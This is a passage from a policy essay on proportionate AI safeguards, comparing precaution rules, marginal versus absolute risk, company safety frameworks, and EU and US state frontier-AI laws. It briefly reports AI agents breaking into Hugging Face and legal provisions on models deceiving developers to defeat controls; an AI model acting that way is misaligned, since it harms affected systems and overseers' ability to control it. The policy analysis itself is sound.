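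Sunstein's objection is convincing against a rule that bans every model until its developer proves it safe. It is much weaker against the Commission's version, which requires decision-makers to consider the costs of precaution. Sunstein accepts that governments may act without certainty, and he supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence is needed to justify a given burden.

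### Ruling danger out or showing that it exists

A developer could act whenever it cannot rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra in August. Or it could wait until someone shows that the model is dangerous. The invented test lets us compare these rules. If 200 models each had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 10 would be dangerous and 190 harmless.

If the developer restricts only models that test positive, it restricts 8 of the dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and misses 2 dangerous ones. If it restricts every model with at least a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, it restricts all 200, because even a model that tests negative has a 1.2 per cent chance. The stricter rule covers the 2 missed models, preventing $16 billion of losses, but also restricts another 171 harmless ones. Safeguards for these 173 extra models are worthwhile at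 $50 million each, or about $8.7 billion in total, but not at $2 billion each, or $346 billion in total.

The estimate of a safeguard's cost matters as much as the estimate of the danger. A developer may count $50 million for computing power and staff but leave out what its users lose. If a broad filter also costs medical researchers $1.95 billion in lost work, the full cost is $2 billion, and suspicion alone no longer justifies acting. Losses to defenders who could not use Astra's full cybersecurity functions also belong in the cost estimate.

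Some measures impose so little burden that developers can justify them under any reasonable estimate of a model's capabilities. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its earlier threshold for automated AI research, and thought the assessment had become too subjective. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published the sabotage risk report that crossing it would have required. The report took staff time but did not keep biologists from using the model.

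Developers can also make precautions less disruptive by building safeguards early. METR notes that recent weapons classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and that using them early gives a company time to reduce false refusals. A company that waits for proof of dangerous capabilities may have only a crude filter when the proof arrives, which would block far more legitimate research than necessary.

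For hosted models, a developer should adopt narrow safeguards that impose little burden when it cannot rule out danger, but require positive evidence of danger before it blocks whole fields of research. It should be stricter about publishing weights. It can exempt some researchers and defenders from the broader restrictions by vetting them.

A developer's judgment that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may become permanent. As models improve, they will keep passing the quick biology tests, and the results of each slow trial will apply to models the developer has already replaced. When a developer restricts a model as a precaution, it should state what result would lead it to relax the restriction and how much weight it would give reassuring results from a trial of an older model.

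## Should required safeguards depend on what other developers do?

A developer that knows exactly what its model can do may still not know which safeguards it needs, because attackers may be able to use other models. Suppose that a model with no filter would lead to one catastrophic attack every 50 years. That is its absolute risk, the harm people would cause with it regardless of what other tools they had. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with no filter, attackers can use that one instead, so the new model's marginal risk, the harm it adds, is close to zero. The developer needs a strong filter if safeguards should match absolute risk, but if they should match marginal risk, the same filter burdens biologists while preventing almost no harm.

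OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for marginal risk in their policies. The case for doing so depends largely on whether the danger comes from people misusing a model or from the model's own behaviour.

### Five models and one attacker

The earlier safety-case example assumed that 100 people a year seriously try to cause a biological catastrophe, and that full help from an unprotected model adds 1 in 5,000 to each person's chance of success. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and attackers can find out which is the least protected. Strong safeguards would let only 1 attacker in 200 get help.

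If one developer installs them, the attackers go to the other four, and the world still suffers one extra catastrophe every 50 years on average. The same is true after four developers have installed them. When the fifth does so, the average gap rises to 10,000 years, provided that an attacker who fails with one model would fail with them all. (If the safeguards fail independently and every attacker tries all five models, the gap is only about 2,000 years.)

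Each developer can truthfully argue that its own safeguards would change nothing as long as its rivals have none. If all five developers act on that argument, the risk stays at its maximum.

Real attackers are probably less thorough. Suppose 40 of the 100 use whichever model they already have, spread evenly over the five, and give up if it refuses. One developer's safeguards would then stop nearly all of the eight attackers who use its model, and cut the total risk by about 8 per cent. If a catastrophe kills 10,000 people, that saves about 16 lives a year on average (0.08 × 1/50 × 10,000), which could easily justify a narrow filter. Timing also matters, because a developer that reaches a dangerous capability months before anyone else has the only model attackers can use, so its marginal risk equals its absolute risk until a rival catches up.

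### Misbehaviour adds up

Attackers can switch to a rival's model, but a model's own misbehaviour does not depend on which other models are available. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and better monitoring at Anthropic or Google would not have stopped them.

Suppose that each of the five systems, without safeguards, would cause a catastrophe through its own actions once every 250 years, and that strong safeguards would make such catastrophes 200 times rarer. Without safeguards, the five systems together would cause one every 50 years, the same rate as in the misuse example.

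| Developers with strong safeguards | Average years between catastrophes from misuse | Average years between catastrophes from misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| One | 50 | 62 |
| Four | 50 | 245 |
| All five | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first developer to act removes about a fifth of the risk from misbehaviour, whatever the others do, so its rivals' carelessness is no reason for it to monitor its own systems less.

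A rival's unprotected model can reduce the misuse risk that a new model adds, but it doesn't reduce the risk added by the new model's own misbehaviour. It only makes that risk look small beside a larger total. A company can miss this difference if it merely compares itself with its rivals. Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are "relatively lower" given the risks other systems "unavoidably" pose.

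### What the companies allow themselves

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to validate this. Even when OpenAI does not use this clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models and their known safeguards when judging whether OpenAI's own are sufficient.

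The clause does not distinguish misuse from misbehaviour, but the condition about overall risk should normally prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards against misbehaviour. It is less likely to prevent OpenAI from relaxing safeguards against misuse. The clause also puts no figure on "meaningfully", so small increases in risk could add up. Five successive increases of 4 per cent would raise the risk by 22 per cent (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22). Confirming a rival's weakness is also easier for some safeguards than for others. OpenAI can buy access to a competitor's product and try the same jailbreaks on it, but it cannot inspect the competitor's internal monitoring or the security of its weights.

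Anthropic used to promise that it would keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. An appendix to the policy now adds commitments for three situations. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

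| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and delay as needed until it can. |
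| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. |

Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the research threshold, so the first two situations are no longer hypothetical. Its promise to delay while it leads may still have little effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic led by three months and needed six to finish its safeguards, its rivals would catch up halfway through, and the promise would lapse.

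The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has separately promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. That is a good rule for any developer, because if companies report only the risk they add, each can look harmless even when the industry as a whole is dangerous.

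### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic argues for this change by pointing out that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Its pause could therefore make the world less safe.

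The five-model example shows that the starting point is correct. The prediction about rivals is less certain, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". When OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September, Anthropic also paused some of its own, which is some evidence that rivals don't always press ahead.

A company with strict safeguards may also lead others to strengthen theirs. In his November essay, Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. If he is right, anyone who treats rivals' safeguards as fixed will underestimate the value of one company's strictness.

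Pausing does put a developer at a disadvantage. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Amodei called this delay "very substantial". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both companies paused anyway, so a frontier developer can evidently withstand stopping by itself for a few weeks. These pauses don't show whether it could withstand stopping for a year.

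The argument also assumes that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the risk and speeding up the race. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem, since leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. But the company is making this judgement about itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, as Karpf is willing to accept for the sake of argument, there is reason to doubt his conclusion, because a company with that much at stake will find it easy to believe that the world needs it to continue.

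Relaxing safeguards to match a careless rival can also do harm later. Suppose developer A's safeguards let 1 attacker in 200 through, and developer B launches an equally capable model that lets 1 in 20 through. All the attackers use B, so a catastrophe is expected about every 1,000 years. A then loosens its safeguards to 1 in 21. Its safeguards are still better than B's and the risk has not changed, so A appears to meet OpenAI's conditions. But when B later improves to 1 in 200, the attackers move to A, and the expected gap between catastrophes rises only to 1,050 years. It would have risen to 10,000 years if A had kept its original safeguards. OpenAI's wording would now require A to tighten its safeguards again to stay ahead of B, but until A did so, B's improvement would barely reduce the risk.

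Making safeguards depend on what competitors do also has a political drawback. A leading company that stops because it cannot make its model safe gives legislators a clear warning. If it continues and publishes a report on marginal risk, the warning is much easier to ignore. The publicity conditions in both policies help a little. Both companies have also asked governments to act, though that is easier than stopping work until regulation arrives. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

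The lone-pause argument is a fair reason for a company not to promise to stop indefinitely while its rivals continue, but a poor reason to weaken safeguards that cost little. Anthropic's best weapons classifiers add about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, which is too little to make a company lose the race. Anthropic largely follows this distinction, since it plans to maintain its existing protections against weapons misuse regardless of what competitors do.

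### When the least protected model is a download

The owner of a hosted model can fix a weak filter, but nobody can recall or repair published weights. A single release can therefore permanently limit what every other developer's filters achieve.

Suppose all five hosted models have strong safeguards, but anyone can download a somewhat weaker model that adds 1 in 20,000 to an attacker's chance of success, a quarter of what a hosted model would add without safeguards. Attackers would use the download and cause about one catastrophe every 200 years. The hosted models' safeguards are still very useful, because without them there would be one about every 50 years. But making them twice as strong would only lengthen the average gap between catastrophes from about 196 years to 198, which would hardly justify blocking more legitimate research.

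If society's limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the hosted developers can't meet it on their own. Other measures, such as checks on who buys synthetic DNA, would have to provide the rest of the reduction. In this case, marginal risk is the right guide for choosing between a strong filter and an even stronger one, while absolute risk shows that the limit still hasn't been met.

A developer can argue that releasing a downloadable model adds no risk because a similar one is already available. This can be true only if the new model gives the same help to the same people. A model that runs on an ordinary laptop may reach attackers who could not afford the hardware for the earlier one. No developer can make this argument for the first model with a given ability, so that release needs the strongest evidence of safety.

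### Proposals for shared thresholds

If all developers kept to the same thresholds, none of them would have to guess what the others might do. OpenAI suggested in November 2025 that frontier companies agree on shared safety principles. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

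In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents.

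OpenAI made its most direct proposal on 30 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

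In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes its present effect, since a limit with no value set can't stop anyone. But the idea has more substance than Downes allows, because a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving on, and a rival's weaker safeguards would not excuse it.

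OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model predicts the next word or word fragment as well as if it were choosing evenly among eight. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss (ln 8 ≈ 2.08), and better models score lower on both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

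Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems, so two companies could stop at the same loss and finish with very different models. An agreement would also need at least one measure of the finished system.

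The five-model example also suggests that such an agreement should address misbehaviour by models before misuse. An agreement on misuse filters may achieve little if one capable developer stays out, because attackers can use that developer's model. An agreement on monitoring would reduce the risk from misbehaviour even if only four of the five joined. OpenAI's choice of monitoring for the first threshold therefore makes sense for an agreement that will probably start without every developer.

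### What an agreement would have to verify

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In that case, companies would break an agreement to slow down unless cheating carried a penalty. But if each company would willingly slow down once it was sure that the others had, verification alone might be enough. Altman's and Amodei's public statements fit this more hopeful description, but relying on them without penalties would be unwise, because an executive who intended to cheat would make the same statements.

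Verification would have to start with the capability measure. Perplexity depends on the text used for the test, and a model trained on that text will score too well. All companies would need to use the same test text, keep it out of their training data, and score the results the same way. They would also need to test their strongest internal models as well as the ones they sell. Inspectors would need records of how each company uses its computing power, so that nobody could train a more capable model in secret.

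Anthropic has begun to publish some of the necessary figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If every developer published these figures in the same form, outsiders could see whether any of them was automating research faster than its oversight could keep up.

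Safeguards are harder to compare. An inspector can try the same jailbreaks on every product and check that monitoring covers every internal system, but judging two companies' safety cases by the same standard is much more difficult, especially when their models and products differ. Companies would also have to report serious incidents to one another quickly, because a safeguard that has failed at one company may soon fail at the others.

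Amodei's embedded evaluators could do much of this work. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An early trial was promising but revealed a serious obstacle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to the company and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and which findings depended on the missing material.

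In a shared agreement, those same competitors are the readers who most need convincing. They would have to trust the evaluators' verdict without seeing the evidence, and they are more likely to do so if one body inspects every company by the same rules. A trusted verdict would also make Anthropic's existing promises more useful, because the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies. It could also make some safeguards less burdensome. Anthropic recommends that companies under a credible common regime not be required to treat one another as potential thieves of their model weights, so each could match its security to the attackers outside the regime.

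## What do AI laws scale their requirements to?

A law can bind every developer without waiting for rivals to agree, but legislators have to choose a measurable basis for deciding who owes which duties. So far they have used the computing power that went into training a model, the model's capabilities, the estimated risk and the size of the company. Duties based on computing power scale with the resources used in training rather than with what the resulting model can do. Duties based on risk depend on both the model's capabilities and the setting in which it is used, while duties based on company size depend on what the developer can afford.

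### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, and the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations, such as multiplications).

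A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can contest the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its test results, number of users and other criteria, and can change the threshold without a new law.

Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. It does not exempt small companies or models with published weights.

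The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose risk measures must be "proportionate to the risks", taking account of severity and probability. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying. The code's safety chapter applies proportionality partly to the amount of work developers must do. Riskier models need closer scrutiny and more detailed documentation, and a developer need not repeat an assessment that still applies. Small and medium-sized firms may report in simpler ways.

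For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, each developer that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then sets criteria for deciding whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin that must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 80 and a model scores 70, but better prompting has raised the scores of similar models by up to 15 points. With a 15-point margin, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

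Developers that sign the code also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This makes the code stricter about when to stop than most company policies. But it sets no maximum probability of harm, so each developer still writes the criteria for judging its own models' risks, and the Commission has to decide whether those criteria are good enough.

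These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them followed a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

### One template in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws share a core template.

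The template sets two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
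| Before releasing a frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Summarise risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers |
| Continuously | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Write, publish and follow a safety framework |
| After a critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same |
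| Internal use of models | No regular report | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require one. In the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in 2028.

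All three laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. This definition is only part of a risk threshold, because it specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, beyond calling the risk "material".

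These laws set a far lower threshold for severity than OpenAI does. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the laws, but its death toll alone would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A framework that covered only the larger disasters would miss some that the laws cover.

The definition also accounts for marginal risk by excluding information that people can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot. This prevents developers from excusing their weak filters by pointing to one another's models.

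### Must the safeguards be any good?

The state laws do not set a standard for safeguards. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it defines capability thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate, but does not specify where the thresholds should be or how much risk may remain. The bill mentions care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" only in its statement of legislative intent, which creates no duty. California's law has a similar statement.

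The laws make a company's own promises enforceable. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first violation of its framework and up to $3 million for each later one. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. For example, the state can act if a company lets one person approve access to its model's weights, but only if the company had promised that two people would approve every access.

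This rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards instead of publishing a pass mark can hardly break its promise. Developers can also lower their standards legally. In New York and Illinois, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. These laws would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 decision to narrow its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4.

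Legislators in California and New York had first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create such a risk, but the amended text repealed that version before it took effect. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but that standard would have let a court find that a company had kept all its promises and still protected people too little.

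Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls, but only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A near miss can fall outside all four. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a law meant to collect evidence about rare disasters should cover them too.

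*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53's approach, which is to let companies design their own safeguards while the law produces evidence for later legislation. It argues that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. This was a good argument for starting with disclosure, since nobody in 2025 could have written a reliable list of safeguards for 2026's models, but it is a weaker argument for stopping there. The paper agrees that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

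### What the December figures do to the compute line

Legislators had good reasons to use computing power. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against data centre records. California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and consider, among other things, whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power does well on all three criteria, whereas a capability test does badly.

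A training-compute threshold may no longer pick out the dangerous models. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

Anthropic's low total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The New York, Illinois and California laws also count these stages, along with fine-tuning and any other material modification. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not "frontier models" under any of the three laws' methods of counting.

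Anthropic very probably remains a frontier developer. Training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to qualify, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs, guesses in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded that threshold. But most of the duties apply to individual models. For a model below the threshold, these laws would not require Anthropic to publish a release report, apply its statutory framework, or report incidents. Illinois's law only "encourages" reports about such models. Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway, so the immediate loss is small. But a less careful company that trained only efficient models, below the threshold, would have no duties under these laws, however capable the models were.

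The EU's lower threshold covers any model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU also counts more of the computing power behind a model, since a recital in the AI Act includes what developers use to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 3 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write the training examples. The EU would count 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is only 8 × 10²⁵ and that the model is exempt. The omission matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers and so gains some of the stronger model's ability with little training compute.

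All of these laws also count every operation equally, regardless of its numerical precision. Chips can perform at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so two developers could use the same chips for the same number of weeks and report very different totals.

Over time, a fixed line also misses some dangerous models and covers more ordinary ones. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After one year the same ability takes 10²⁶ operations, which no longer exceeds the states' line, and after four years it is below the EU's as well. Cheaper chips also bring ordinary models above the line. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's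 disclosure suggests that such projections may be too high, but by 2030 many of the models above the line would still be well behind the frontier.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations would fix the first error for a few years but make the second worse. Updating the threshold every year would help more. California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but legislators would have to amend the law to adopt them. The EU's arrangement is better because the Commission can designate a capable model regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

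A simple comparison shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Suppose four general-purpose models would all give a novice the same help with a weapon:

| Training and developer | EU | The three states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, company with $20 billion in revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties |
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations, same company | Systemic-risk duties | No duties specific to this model |
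| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, start-up with $50 million in revenue | Systemic-risk duties, perhaps with simpler reporting | Basic release report and incident reports, but no framework |
| 5 × 10²⁴ operations, same start-up | Basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates it | None |

The four rows differ because the laws don't scale their requirements to capability alone. Even if capability could be measured perfectly, these rules would not cover a specialised model trained only on biological data, because both the EU and the states limit them to general-purpose models.

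### Should small companies be exempt?

Much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If a framework, risk assessments and reports cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20 per cent for one with $10 million. Rules that only large companies can afford would also protect those companies from competition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million.

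The compute threshold already excludes most small companies, though. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A start-up that can spend that much on training can probably also pay for a safety framework.

Revenue is also a poor measure of resources for a company funded by investors. A laboratory could raise $3 billion, spend $1 billion on training and have no sales. New York's original law would have handled this case better, because it based coverage on developers' spending on computing power. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how legislators replaced that test with a revenue threshold. The revenue test also lags behind growth, since a company whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 does not become "large" until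 2028.

The more basic objection is that a weapon made with a start-up's model kills as many people as one made with Google's. Attackers looking for the least protected model may well choose one from an exempt start-up. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he later signed, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds an exemption based on revenue.

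In New York's text, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, but the penalties section sets no fine for those that don't.

In judging proportionality, company size is relevant to balance, because the same paperwork is a heavier burden for a small firm, but not to sufficiency, because being small does not reduce the residual risk. A law could reasonably let a start-up file a ten-page framework instead of a hundred-page one, use a free public testing service and report once a year, but it should not let the start-up release a weapons-capable model with a weaker filter.

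### A ladder of duties

Anthropic has called for a "regulatory ladder", in which requirements rise as the risks from AI do. This resembles Anthropic's own early safety levels, except that governments would define the levels and every developer would have to comply.

A ladder can also use different measures at different heights. A cheap, rough measure is good enough for light duties, because mistakes cost little, whereas heavy duties need better evidence. One possible version would look like this:

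| Rung | What puts a developer on it | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or matches such a model on standard tests | Run a standard set of tests for dangerous abilities and report the results |
| 2 | The tests cannot rule out serious help for novices making weapons | Add a narrow filter, monitoring and security against criminal groups, and report near misses |
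| 3 | There is positive evidence of catastrophic capability | Show that the remaining risk is below a limit set in law before release or large-scale internal use |

The first tier of requirements depends mainly on computing power, the second on capability and the third on risk. A start-up whose harmless model crosses the computing threshold would pay for some tests but face no further requirements. An efficient model, like many of 2026's Claude models, would be covered even if it fell below that threshold, because strong test results would also qualify it.

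This answers part of a complaint from David Sacks, a technology investor, about a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him objecting that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On the assumptions above, that many operations cost about $14 million, and the price is falling, so he is probably right that many start-ups will reach the threshold. How much this matters depends on what the bill would then require of them, because a few tests would be a tolerable burden but a licensing process might not be.

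Safety advocates attacked the same draft from the other side. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained that the draft put Anthropic's existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as what its author is asking for. This is a particular danger for a ladder of requirements, because if Congress enacts the lower rungs and leaves the upper ones for later, the result is a disclosure law.

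Specifying safeguards for higher capability levels in advance is difficult, as Anthropic found when it could not define ASL-4. A legislature could provide that if a model reaches a level with no agreed safeguards, its developer may not release it or expand its internal use until a regulator approves some. Developers would then have a strong reason to help write the missing standards before they needed them.

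Any ladder based on test results also gives developers a motive to test badly, since a model that seems harmless stays on the bottom rung. The wording of the second rung reduces this problem, because a developer that tests poorly cannot rule out danger, but somebody still has to decide whether the testing was good enough.

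## Who should judge whether safeguards are proportionate?

For most frontier models, the chief executive of the company that sells the model ultimately decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The EU and the three American states require companies to explain or report some of their reasoning, but none of them requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

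### How the companies decide

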